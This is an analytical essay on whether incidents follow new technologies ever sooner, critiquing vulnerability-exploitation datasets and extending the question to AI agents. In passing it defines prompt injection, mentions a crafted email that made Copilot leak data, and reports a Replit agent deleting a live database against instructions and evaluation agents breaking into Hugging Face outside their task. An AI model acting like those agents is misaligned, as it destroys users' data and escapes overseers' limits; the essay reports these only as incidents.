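# Measuring the lag between technology adoption, safety controls and serious incidents, and what it can predict about AI agents

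## The claim and the intervals it could refer to

New computing technologies tend to reach the public before the measures that protect their users are ready. Some time usually passes between a technology's launch and the first incident that seriously harms someone. Many security writers argue that this delay has shrunk from one technology to the next and will shrink again with AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, with some independence. If the claim is right, companies that deploy agents have less time to add protections after launch than the builders of the web or the cloud had.

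### Who makes the claim

The blog essay *Agentic AI Security* states the claim directly, saying that agents are repeating the history of computer security "within a compressed timeline". Its main comparison is with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988. According to the essay, an agent version lacks only a dense enough network of connected agents. In TechRadar's *From cloud to Agentic AI*, an executive at the security company Zscaler compares AI with cloud computing and expects it to follow the same path, "only faster". The essay *Legacy security is the real enterprise AI bottleneck* also describes history repeating, but doesn't claim that it is happening faster. It says browser makers took twenty years to learn how to isolate untrusted code and operating-system makers took forty, and that agent developers are now rediscovering the same lessons.

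None of these writers gives the timeline a start date and an end date. In *We Are Building AI Agents Faster Than We Can Secure Them*, for example, Trent (2026) looks back at security failures in cloud services and software supply chains and writes that "agents compress that timeline". Two sentences later, he writes that the gap between a working demo and proof of safety is "wider and growing faster". A shrinking timeline and a widening gap could both be real, but they are different quantities and need different evidence.

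Government announcements can be more restrained. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance on agents with partners from four other countries, it warned of new risks such as privilege escalation (an agent gaining more access than it should have). It made no claim about how soon incidents would follow.

### Flaws, fixes and agents

Most of the numbers behind the claim come from records of software flaws, which use several specific terms. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use to get in. *Disclosure* is its first public announcement. A disclosed vulnerability normally receives a *CVE*, a standard identifier with a public record. The software's maker then releases a *patch* that repairs the flaw, which each user has to install. *Exploitation* is the use of a vulnerability in a real attack, which does not include publishing code that could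 attack it.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before it is disclosed, though usage varies. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a 2025 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines the term in its glossary by the absence of a fix. Some datasets also count vulnerabilities first exploited on the day of disclosure.

A *KEV catalogue* is a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA keeps the best-known one. According to *KEVGraph* (2026), each entry includes the CVE, the date CISA added it, and a deadline for federal agencies to deal with it. The date added can be long after the attacks began. *GCVE* (2026), a proposal for decentralised vulnerability records, treats each entry as an assertion by one observer at one time, so two catalogues can differ without either being wrong.

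Agents have a weakness of their own because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no built-in barrier between them. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. In the indirect version, the attacker puts that text in something the agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page.

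Agents also need a way to reach their tools. The most widely used standard for this is the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. To let agents use a database, for example, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which any agent that follows the protocol can connect to. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites a count of more than 70,000 potential servers about fifteen months after launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers.

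### Four intervals on one timeline

With these terms in place, the claim about "the delay" could refer to any of the following.

| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment to incident | First real use outside the developer's tests | First event in which a real party suffers substantial harm |
| Disclosure to exploitation | First public announcement of a flaw | First known use of that flaw in an attack |
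| Disclosure to fix | First public announcement of a flaw | Release of a patch |
| Adoption to controls | A given share of users has the technology | The same share has the protection |

**Deployment to incident** is closest to what writers on agents seem to mean, and it is the hardest interval to find in data. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied a similar interval, the "honeymoon" between the release of a software version and the discovery of its first vulnerability. They concluded that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. But discovering a flaw does not in itself cause harm.

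Ordinary vulnerability records alone are not enough to compute the time from deployment to exploitation. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) built a system that gives every interval exactly one start and one end and separates disclosure, exploitation, published exploit code and patch. They marked the date on which a flaw entered the software "not available" because the records list affected version numbers without dates.

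The striking published figures are for the time from **disclosure to exploitation**. The NCSC states that this time "has shrunk to days" and that AI will almost certainly reduce it further. Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse* puts the median at 771 days in 2018 and zero in 2025. The starting point varies between sources. Vakulov's *AI Agents Are Accelerating Cyberattacks. Is Your Defense Ready?* (2026) refers to the time between *discovery* and exploitation, which begins earlier, when somebody first finds the flaw.

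The time from **disclosure to fix** depends on the software's maintainers. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) reports a median of 34 days to a fix in source code. This interval need not shrink when the others do. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) defines time-to-fix as the time from disclosure to a patched release. It reports that a related measure, the average lifespan of a vulnerability, rose by 85% across the open-source package collections it covers.

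A released patch also protects a system only after someone installs it. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) therefore counts a flaw's exploitable lifetime from the release of the faulty code to the installation of the patch. Zero Day Clock puts the time organisations take to test and deploy a patch at about 20 days.

**Adoption to controls** covers protections much broader than a single patch. The standard example is HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. Its technical pieces were in place by about 2000, yet Bucknall and colleagues note that half of the most popular websites still defaulted to the unencrypted version in 2017. For MCP, the length of this interval depends on what counts as having the control. In March 2025, only four months after launch, the specification added an optional way for servers to check whether a client had permission to connect. But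 an optional feature can take far longer to reach most servers, and longer still to work properly on them.

The control *lag* is a length of time, while the control *gap* is a difference in percentage points on one date, and people often confuse them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the gap between AI adoption and security readiness as "widening". It then cites a survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, and 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment. These figures come from a single survey, so they cannot show that a gap is growing, and the 66% measures expectation rather than adoption.

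*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful. It writes control lag as

$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}},$$

meaning that important changes to deployed systems come at shorter intervals than people need to assess them and respond. The paper adds that the inequality does not establish a widening gap. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can hold back deployment until the response is ready.

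### How exploitation can speed up while harm comes no sooner

Two hypothetical products each have their first serious incident 1,500 days after launch, when attackers exploit a disclosed flaw. Researchers disclosed the flaw in the older product on day 1,400 and the one in the newer product on day 1,499. The time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen from 100 days to one, but the time from deployment to incident has not changed.

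The arithmetic behind this is a simple sum. Where the first serious incident comes from exploitation of a disclosed flaw,

deployment to incident = deployment to disclosure + disclosure to exploitation.

(This assumes that the attack and the harm happen on the same day.) A fall in the last term shortens the total only if the middle term does not grow by as much. Even if the middle term stays fixed, the effect can be small, because that term is often so large. In *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a study of open-source software, a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks before disclosure and then took 4.4 weeks to fix. The researchers warn that their method probably overstates the 218 weeks. If the figure is right, it equals 1,526 days, and cutting the exploitation delay from 100 days to one would reduce the total by about 6%, from 1,626 days to 1,527.

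Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software, is a similar case. The flaw had been in the code since 2013. It became public in December 2021 and, according to Zero Day Clock, attacks began within hours. An analyst could honestly report a delay of eight years or of less than a day, depending on whether they count from the flaw's introduction or its disclosure.

### Three roles for AI

The relevant interval also depends on the AI's role in the incident. The AI can be the attacker's tool, the system under attack, or the cause of the damage when there is no attacker.

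**As the attacker's tool**, AI can find flaws and write exploits faster than people can, which is the mechanism behind the NCSC's forecast. The time from disclosure to exploitation measures this effect fairly directly. Other speed figures measure different things. For example, *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) cites an intrusion in which AI cut roughly two weeks of human work to under ten hours. That figure is the length of an attack, which could shrink without any change in how long attackers wait before starting one.

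When an agent is **the system under attack**, exploitation timing applies as it does to any other software with flaws, but sometimes people disagree about whether a flaw exists. In April 2026 the firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official development kits can pass a command from a configuration file to the operating system without checking it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes trusted configurations, and that application developers were responsible for safeguards. This case therefore has a disclosure date but no agreed flaw to fix.

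Time to exploitation can't be measured for incidents with no attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, after repeated instructions to change nothing. Nobody had disclosed or exploited a vulnerability. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes this among 92 failures without an adversary in a catalogue of 487 records. Even if time to exploitation fell to zero everywhere, we couldn't directly infer from it when the next such deletion will happen.

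The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, falls between these roles. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation, and they acted outside their task. Lorica observes that most of the weaknesses in recent incidents were ordinary ones, such as accounts with too much access. Such weaknesses usually have no CVE or disclosure date, so time-to-exploit figures omit them even when attackers exploit them.

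### A version that evidence could refute

To be testable, the claim must specify a parameter, a population, a period, and a result that would count against it. The following version does this for the interval from deployment to incident.

- **Population:** every software platform that reached a million users within a year of release, whether or not anything later went wrong with it.
- **Parameter:** the share of those platforms that had a serious incident within 24 months of release.
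- **Period:** platforms released from 2005 to 2014, compared with those released from 2015 to 2024.
- **Refuting result:** the data rule out a rise of ten percentage points or more between the two groups.

The thresholds are arbitrary, but researchers have to set them before looking at the data. The extension to agents is a prediction that agent platforms released in 2025 and 2026 will show a higher share than the 2015–2024 group. The full results would be available at the end of 2028.

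The definition of a serious incident also needs to be set in advance. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that existing definitions differ on whether harm must occur. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires it, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts "near harm". In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Kumar and colleagues class this as a demonstration because no source documented harm to a customer. It might end the measured interval for Copilot if near misses counted, but not if the test required substantial harm.

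Even a clear rise in the 24-month share would leave open *why* incidents were coming sooner. Suppose a technology gains *g* users each month, and each month of use by one person carries the same small chance *h* of a serious incident. After *t* months people have accumulated *gt*²/2 user-months, and the probability of no incident so far is

$$S(t) = e^{-hgt^2/2}.$$

The median wait is therefore $\sqrt{2\ln 2/(hg)}$. A technology that gains users sixteen times as fast reaches its first serious incident in a quarter of the time, even if each user is as safe as before. This could also be true of agents, given how quickly MCP spread. Testing for it requires a second parameter, serious incidents per user-month. If the 24-month share rises but this rate does not, faster adoption is enough to explain the change, and we can reject the idea that each new technology is *less safe to use* than the last.

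The interval from disclosure to exploitation needs a separate test. For each disclosure year from 2018 to 2024, the test would measure the share of vulnerabilities exploited within 30 days of disclosure, among those exploited within a year, counting attacks before disclosure in both groups. A flat or falling share would refute the claim of acceleration. A rising share would support it for known software flaws, but not necessarily for new platforms, whose 24-month incident share could stay the same even if the 30-day share doubled.

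## Published series on the time from disclosure to exploitation

Four published series track how soon attackers exploit software flaws. For 2025, they put the typical delay at zero days, minus seven days, five days and 120 days. A negative delay means that the attacks came first. The figures differ so much because each series measures the delay between different dates. Some also group flaws by the year of disclosure, and others by the year of the first known attack.

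### Zero Day Clock

Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* describes how to calculate the most quoted figure, the fall from 771 days to zero. The project counts from the day a flaw appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public database of CVEs. It includes only flaws with confirmed exploitation, about 1.5% of the total, which it finds in two KEV catalogues, CISA's and a larger one from the security company VulnCheck. The count ends on the exploitation date in those catalogues, which in CISA's case is the day the agency added the entry. The catalogues have few dates for flaws published before 2022, so the project fills those gaps with dates from VulnCheck's database of exploit code.

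Five rules then clean the data:

1. Discard exploitation dates before 2010, which are database defaults.
2. Discard delays below −180 days, which come from CVEs assigned long after the event.
3. Sort flaws by the year in the CVE identifier, because the NVD sometimes gives old flaws new publication dates.
4. Record a delay of zero when both dates fall on the same day and the source gives no time of day.
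5. Leave out cohorts before 2018. (A cohort here is all the flaws from one year, followed together.)

| CVE year | Median delay (days) | Trimmed mean (days) | Flaws | Exploited on or before disclosure day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 273 | 19% |
| 2019 | 485 | 613 | 295 | 22% |
| 2020 | 231 | 487 | 359 | 23% |
| 2021 | 68 | 304 | 486 | 31% |
| 2022 | 68 | 263 | 450 | 34% |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 127 | 505 | 42% |
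| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 620 | 48% |
| 2025 | 0.0 | 21 | 483 | 54% |
| 2026 (to May) | 0.0 | 2.4 | 44 | 68% |

The trimmed mean leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of delays. The median stops being informative once attackers exploit more than half of a cohort by disclosure day. The median was 0.0 in both 2025 and 2026, even though the share in the last column rose by 14 points.

The project also extends the trend into the future. According to Zero Day Clock, it fits the yearly medians by least squares to the curve

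$$\text{TTE}(y) = a\,e^{-b(y-2018)},$$

where TTE is the time to exploit and *y* is the year. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, a paper on EU product-security law, repeats the resulting forecast of a one-day median by 2028. He also cites the fit's R² of 0.98, meaning that the curve accounts for 98% of the variation in the medians.

Fitting the curve to the medians in the table reproduces that R², with *a* ≈ 794 days and *b* ≈ 0.63. But the fitted curve puts the median at about 19 days for 2024 and 10 days for 2025, while the recorded medians were half a day and zero. In 2024 the recorded median had already reached the level forecast for 2028. R² stays high because least squares gives most weight to the largest values, which are the medians for 2018 to 2020. The flaws behind those medians are older than both catalogues.

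### VulnCheck

VulnCheck's own reports use much of the same evidence but group it differently. Each report covers the flaws first reported as exploited in a given period, however old the flaws were, and measures the time from publication of the CVE to the earliest evidence of exploitation.

By this method, the share of flaws that attackers had exploited on or before publication day shows no clear trend. *2024 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity) reported 23.6% of 768 flaws for 2024, compared with 27% for 2023. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported a rise to 28.96% of 884 flaws in 2025, but called the timing of exploitation "highly consistent" with 2024. In the first half of 2026, the share was 23.43% of 495 flaws, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

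The median, however, fell from 192 days in 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *768 CVEs Exploited in the Wild in 2024*) to 120 in 2025 and 80 in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) includes counts by length of delay, which show where the latest fall came from.

| Delay after CVE publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or attack came first | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
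| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

Attackers had exploited 38% of the flaws within a month of publication in 2025 and 39% in early 2026 (the sum of the first two rows). The median fell mainly because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share of the total.

The contrast with Zero Day Clock is larger still. For 2025 one project reports a median of zero and the other a median of 120 days, from overlapping catalogues. Yet they agree on how many flaws attackers exploited by publication day: 54% of Zero Day Clock's 483 flaws is about 261, and VulnCheck counted 256. What differs is the total they divide by. VulnCheck's 884 includes 320 flaws that were already more than a year old. Zero Day Clock assigns such flaws to earlier cohorts, where they *lengthen* the delay for those years. Its 2025 cohort also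 lacks any flaw that attackers will first exploit in 2027. (The match is less close for 2024, with about 298 flaws against 181, although VulnCheck has since added evidence for that year.)

VulnCheck also influences its own figures, because it issues CVEs. In the first half of 2025, the share exploited by publication day reached 32.1% of 432 flaws. Garrity (2025) explains in *State of Exploitation* that VulnCheck had issued at least 32 CVEs for flaws already under attack, which it found in the records of Shadowserver, a nonprofit that monitors attacks. A flaw that gets its CVE this way always counts as exploited by publication day. Without those 32, the share would be about 27%, and nearly two-thirds of the rise over 2024 would disappear.

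Garrity's 2026 analysis also sorts flaws by publication date, which better reflects the situation of someone facing a newly announced flaw. About 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 entered the catalogue within 31 days, which he considers in line with 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). The number of published CVEs grew by 45% in six months, so the average new CVE was less likely to be exploited early than before, though evidence for the newest ones is still coming in.

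### Mandiant and Google

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, measures the delay from the release of the *patch* to exploitation. Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit* gives Mandiant's mean as 63 days for 2018–2019 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives 32 days for 2021–2022 and five days for 2023. Its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives −1 day for 2024, and Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025.

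The mean appears to include zero-days, which Mandiant defines as flaws exploited before a patch exists, in every year from 2021 to 2025. If only some years included them, the values would not form one series. The 2024 and 2025 means must include zero-days because they are negative. For 2021 to 2023, Help Net Security describes the mean as covering exploitation "before or after a patch is released", which implies that zero-days are included too.

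The 63-day figure is harder to check. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), Mandiant's original report on the period, covers 60 flaws and gives percentages rather than a mean. Two of the flaws, with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012, were first known to be exploited in 2019, many years after their patches. Even if each took only six years, these two alone would add 73 days to the mean of all 60. To get 63, Mandiant must have offset them with negative delays for zero-days, left out extreme cases, or used a different set of flaws.

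The grouping did change. The 60 flaws were those "either exploited or assigned a CVE number" between early 2018 and the third quarter of 2019, so a flaw from 2010 could be included. The later studies covered 246 flaws disclosed in 2021 and 2022, and 138 disclosed in 2023, which excluded older flaws first exploited in those years. This change removes the longest delays, so it would lower the mean even if attackers behaved as before. The fall from 32 days to five is a better comparison because both studies grouped flaws by disclosure year, though late attacks may still be missing from each. For 2025, Kutscher gives neither the number of flaws nor the grouping.

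Attacks on patched flaws offer another check because the reports give their timing separately. In the 2018–2019 sample, attackers first exploited 42% of flaws after the patch, including 12% of the full sample within a week and another 15% within a month. So about 29% of the flaws first exploited after the patch were attacked within a week, and 64% within a month. For 2023, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024) gives 29% and 56%. The samples are small, at roughly 25 and 41 flaws, but they show no acceleration in the first month. The zero-day share did rise, from 58% to 70%, and the number of very long delays also changed, with only two of the patched flaws from 2023 taking more than six months.

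CPO Magazine also says companies may have become better at detecting zero-days, in which case the 2023 figures may be closer to what was already happening in earlier years. Counts from Google's threat-intelligence group show little sign of a surge since then. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) tracked 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

Counting from the patch also makes the mean depend on how quickly software makers release patches. A Windows flaw in the 2018–2019 sample became public in December 2018 and was patched five months later. If an attack had come one month after disclosure, the lag would be about +30 days counted from disclosure but −120 days counted from the patch. Across that sample, patches came an average of nine days after disclosure. If the same was true in 2025, Mandiant's mean of −7 days would be +2 days counted from disclosure.

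Mandiant's early data also conflicts with Zero Day Clock's earliest figures. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers exploited most of the flaws in Mandiant's sample before a patch existed, while Zero Day Clock puts the share exploited by disclosure day at 19% for 2018 and 22% for 2019. Mandiant's sample probably leans towards serious intrusions, so the shares need not match. Still, Zero Day Clock's starting median of 771 days is hard to accept as a description of attackers in general, because a study made at the time found that they exploited flaws much sooner.

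### Rapid7

The security company Rapid7 (2026) reported that the median time from a flaw's publication to its inclusion in CISA's KEV catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 days in 2025. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026).

Rapid7 therefore measures the time until a government agency lists a flaw, which can be days after the first known attack. Tenable's *Why Early Visibility Matters* covers CVEs from January 2024 to September 2025. The median time from disclosure to a flaw's appearance in CISA's catalogue was 10 days, compared with five for Tenable's own records of known exploitation. That difference is larger than the 3.5-day fall in Rapid7's median. Suppose attackers first exploit flaws on the second day after disclosure in two successive years, but CISA lists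 them on day eight in the first year and day five in the next. Rapid7's median would fall by three days although attackers had not sped up.

Rapid7 also found that exploitation of newly disclosed flaws in the two highest severity bands rose from 71 cases in 2024 to 146 in 2025. This count doesn't measure how long attackers waited, and the growth may not have lasted. Rapid7's *AI threats are here* (2026) reports 40 newly exploited flaws in the second quarter of 2026, which it describes as "roughly steady", while disclosures of severe flaws had doubled in a year to 8,539.

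The two companies also disagree about the role of AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Rapid7 credits AI with shortening the time to exploitation, but Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Neither company's delay figures separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

### The four series side by side

| Series | Start date | End date | Flaws included | Summary statistic |
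|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | NVD publication | Exploitation date in a KEV catalogue, with exploit-code dates filling early gaps | Confirmed exploited, by year in CVE identifier | Median: 771 days (2018), 0 (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Confirmed exploited, by year of first evidence | Share by publication day: 23.6% (2024), 28.96% (2025) |
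| Mandiant | Patch release | First known exploitation, sometimes an estimate | 2018–2019: exploited or given a CVE in the period; 2021–2023: by disclosure year; 2025: grouping not given | Mean: 63 days (2018–2019), −7 (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Listing by CISA | Flaws on CISA's list, apparently newly disclosed ones | Median: 8.5 days (2024), 5.0 (2025); mean: 61, then 28.5 |

These series cannot be combined into one longer trend, and even series that used the same definition might still have different averages. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* cites another series, in which the mean time from public disclosure to observed exploitation fell from 745 days to 44 days over six years. Its starting value is almost twelve times the highest mean in Mandiant's series.

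### Brian Martin's criticism of Zero Day Clock

In March 2026, Brian Martin, writing as Jericho, criticized Zero Day Clock in detail in a blog post also titled *Zero Day Clock*. He works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database, so he has long experience with such records and an interest in showing that free ones fall short. Martin likes the project's idea but thinks its chart mainly reflects skewed data. He concedes that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data.

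His first complaint is that the site gave two definitions of its central measure. The main page defined it as the time from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation, while another page defined it as the time from *public* disclosure to when a confirmed exploit "becomes available". A flaw can be public long before it has a CVE, and exploit code can exist for months before anyone attacks with it.

Zero Day Clock's reproducibility guide, last audited on 11 May 2026, partly answers this. It limits the dataset to flaws with confirmed exploitation and says that exploit-code records never decide which flaws are included. Those records can still supply the end date for older flaws, so the early cohorts mix exploitation dates with exploit-code dates. This would tend to shorten the early delays, so it can't explain the decline. But the project's other method page must describe a different calculation,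 because it still refers to the time to a "first working exploit" and lists the creation dates of public code repositories among its end dates.

Martin's objection to the start dates is more serious. CVE records do not contain the date a flaw became public. His example is a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that was public in 1983 but has a CVE identifier from 1999. Commercial databases do track disclosure dates, but VulnCheck confirmed to him that Zero Day Clock doesn't use its commercial data.

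The guide keeps NVD publication as the start date, so this objection still applies. The rule against delays below −180 days removes only the extreme cases. If a CVE appears five months after both the disclosure and the first attack, the flaw still counts as a zero-day. Tenable found that, for the flaws it covers, NVD publication came 15.2 days after initial disclosure on average. Moving every start date back by 15 days would change the 2018 median by about 2% but raise the 2025 median from zero to about 15 days. After this change, a flaw disclosed on day 0, attacked on day 10 and published in the NVD on day 15 would no longer look like a zero-day.

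Late start dates could also help explain why zero-day counts differ. For 2024, Martin found 320 on Zero Day Clock and 89 in VulnDB. The guide's later table implies about 298, still far above the VulnDB count. VulnDB held more exploited flaws in total than VulnCheck (6,810 against 4,621), so a smaller collection does not explain its lower number. Google's count of 78 is also much closer to VulnDB's. Part of the difference arises because Zero Day Clock includes exploitation on the day of disclosure. Garrity, whose catalogue supplies much of the data, cautions in his report on 2025 that not all same-day cases are zero-days.

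If the true figure for 2024 were 89, the zero-day share of that cohort would be about 14% instead of 48%. That is below the 19% reported for 2018, but it doesn't show that the share fell, because nobody has applied the same correction to 2018. The guide does not address the discrepancy. Its audit checked the number of flaws, the grouping and the yearly results against expected values, and a flaw with the wrong disclosure date would pass all of those checks.

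The guide does more to address Martin's complaints about access to the data. He had asked the project to share its raw data and to give the size of the population from which its roughly 3,500 flaws were drawn. The guide now gives the 1.5% figure and lists public sources from which anyone can rebuild the dataset. The dataset still excludes exploited flaws without a CVE, and VulnDB has more than 800 of those.

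Martin also objects to starting in 2018, because almost nobody was cataloguing exploited flaws then. The guide excludes earlier cohorts for the same reason, citing "no systematic KEV coverage before 2018". But the guide also gives November 2021 as the date CISA's KEV catalogue opened.

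## How a constant delay can look like a shrinking one

The median time to exploit can fall for years even if attackers get no faster. This happens if analysts have watched the newest flaws for less time than the oldest ones, or if the catalogues that supply the dates began long after the oldest flaws became public. Both are true of Zero Day Clock's series, in which the median fell from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to zero for those from 2025.

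### The same delay with less follow-up

A dataset has *right truncation* when it includes only cases in which the final event has already happened. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Those whose symptoms began on 20 March had died in less than 16 days, and those whose symptoms began on 31 March in less than five. The later patients would therefore seem to die faster, even if the usual time from symptoms to death had not changed.

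Lists of exploited vulnerabilities have the same problem, because a flaw joins the list only once someone has seen an attack on it. Suppose that in every cohort, attackers exploit 30% of the flaws on the day of disclosure. They get to the rest after an exponential delay with a mean of 1,000 days, which means that the daily chance of a first attack on each remaining flaw never changes. (This ignores flaws that attackers never exploit.) The share exploited by day *t* is

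$$F(t) = 1 - 0.7\,e^{-t/1000}.$$

After *c* days of follow-up, the list contains a share *F*(*c*) of the flaws. Flaws hit on day 0 make up 0.3/*F*(*c*) of the list. The observed median is the delay *m* at which *F*(*m*) = *F*(*c*)/2, or zero if flaws hit on day 0 make up more than half of the list.

| Follow-up | Flaws on the list so far | Observed median (days) | Observed mean (days) | Day-0 share |
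|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 96% | 300 | 574 | 31% |
| 6 years | 92% | 261 | 489 | 33% |
| 4 years | 84% | 186 | 359 | 36% |
| 2 years | 66% | 46 | 176 | 45% |
| 1 year | 51% | 0 | 71 | 58% |

With unlimited follow-up, every cohort would have a median of 337 days, a mean of 700 days and a day-0 share of 30%. But the observed medians, plotted by year of disclosure, would fall from 300 days to zero, because the observed median is zero for any cohort with less than about 560 days of follow-up.

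Comparisons between AI agents and older technologies have the same limit. MCP came out in November 2024, so as of December 2026, any incident involving it must have happened within about 25 months of its release. If an analyst averages the delays only for platforms that have already had a serious incident, the average for agents will be short even if their typical delay is long.

### Whether truncation can produce a negative mean

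Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, anticipates this objection. He reports a mean of −23 hours for 2026 and accepts that a partial year biases it downwards. But he argues that because the bias "can only pull a number toward zero", more data will change the size of the mean but not its sign.

This is correct for a single flaw. No amount of missing data turns a positive delay into a negative one. A mean is different, because truncation removes the long positive delays that would have offset the negative ones. Suppose attackers exploit 30% of flaws 60 days *before* disclosure and the rest after the same exponential delay as before. The full mean is

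$$0.3 \times (-60) + 0.7 \times 1000 = 682 \text{ days}.$$

Suppose an analyst counts only the attacks seen up to 30 days after disclosure. These include all of the early attacks but only about 3% of the others, and their mean delay is −55 days. If the analyst keeps watching the same flaws, the mean rises and becomes positive after about 246 days, so longer follow-up alone can change its sign.

Gerlach also notes that the published mean is trimmed, and says it could go negative only if most of the distribution had moved. In this example, trimming 5% from each end makes the 30-day mean slightly more negative, at −59 days, although nothing has moved. The actual published mean changed sign during the year. It was 1.6 days when Brian Martin, writing as Jericho, criticised the project in March, and 2.4 days in the guide that Zero Day Clock audited in May.

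A mean of −23 hours is also less than a day from zero, and many of the dates used to calculate it have no time of day. Zero Day Clock lists this as a limitation, because a flaw that CISA adds on the day of publication can seem to have a negative delay. The later guide sets most such cases to zero. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a less obvious error in one catalogue, which had copied the CVE's publication time into its own listing date for 375 entries. Treating those as real listing dates raised the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 69 to 157, and most of the extra ones were early by a fraction of a second.

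### Catalogues that opened late

CISA's list opened on 3 November 2021 with 287 entries. Suppose attackers exploited a flaw on the day it was disclosed in 2018, and an analyst uses the date it was added to CISA's list as the exploitation date. The measured delay will be at least 1,038 days, the time from the last day of 2018 to the day the list opened. For a flaw disclosed on 1 January 2018, it will be at least 1,402 days.

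The minimum delay is 673 days for a flaw from 2019 and 307 days for one from 2020, and there is no minimum for flaws disclosed after the list opened. Delays measured only from the list's dates would therefore appear to shrink by about a year with each cohort, even if attackers had exploited every flaw immediately.

Zero Day Clock's 2018 median of 771 days is below the 1,038-day minimum, so at least half of that cohort must have dates from another source. VulnCheck, its other main source, has a similar weakness, since Jericho notes that it wasn't founded until 2021. He also says later research can't easily fill the gap because more than 15 years of attack data have no direct link to a CVE. Early intrusion-detection systems had signatures for specific CVEs, but their makers soon moved to generic ones that could catch many variants of an attack.

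Of the 3,756 exploitation dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected, 1,041 fall on days when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog. These dates show when the catalogue added its entries, and exploitation often began years earlier. Even direct observations can start late. A honeypot, a decoy system that records attacks, detects only attempts against itself, and only from the day its operators start looking for a given flaw.

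A late start can also remove flaws from the data altogether. Suppose the observers of the oldest cohort in the constant-delay example start three years after disclosure, record only first attacks that occur from then on, and stop at year eight. Their list would contain none of the day-0 flaws, and its median would be about 1,640 days. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* analyses similar data on AIDS patients infected through blood transfusions, who were included only if they were diagnosed between 1982 and 1986. Statisticians call this kind of selection *double truncation*. For software flaws, it removes short delays from the oldest cohorts and long delays from the newest.

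Right truncation makes little difference to old cohorts. In the example, the median falls by only 13% between eight and six years of follow-up, while Zero Day Clock's median fell by 70% between 2018 and 2020. The late start of the catalogues is a more likely explanation for that early fall. Right truncation matters more for the cohorts after 2023.

### The rise that truncation does not explain

Zero Day Clock's percentages imply that attackers had exploited about 52 flaws by disclosure day in the 2018 cohort and about 261 in the 2025 cohort. Short follow-up can't produce this rise, because it only leaves out late attacks. In the constant-delay example, the number of flaws exploited by disclosure day stays the same while the total shrinks. In Zero Day Clock's data, the total grew from 273 to 483. Almost all of that growth came from flaws exploited by disclosure day, since the number exploited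 later was 221 for 2018 and 222 for 2025.

One possible reason is that there were more flaws to exploit. The CVE programme published roughly 16,500 records in 2018 and 48,000 in 2025. Dividing by these totals, the share of CVEs exploited by disclosure day rose from about 0.3% to 0.5%. That is a 1.7-fold rise, compared with fivefold for the raw count. (If many of the additional CVEs describe minor flaws that no attacker would want, this division overcorrects.)

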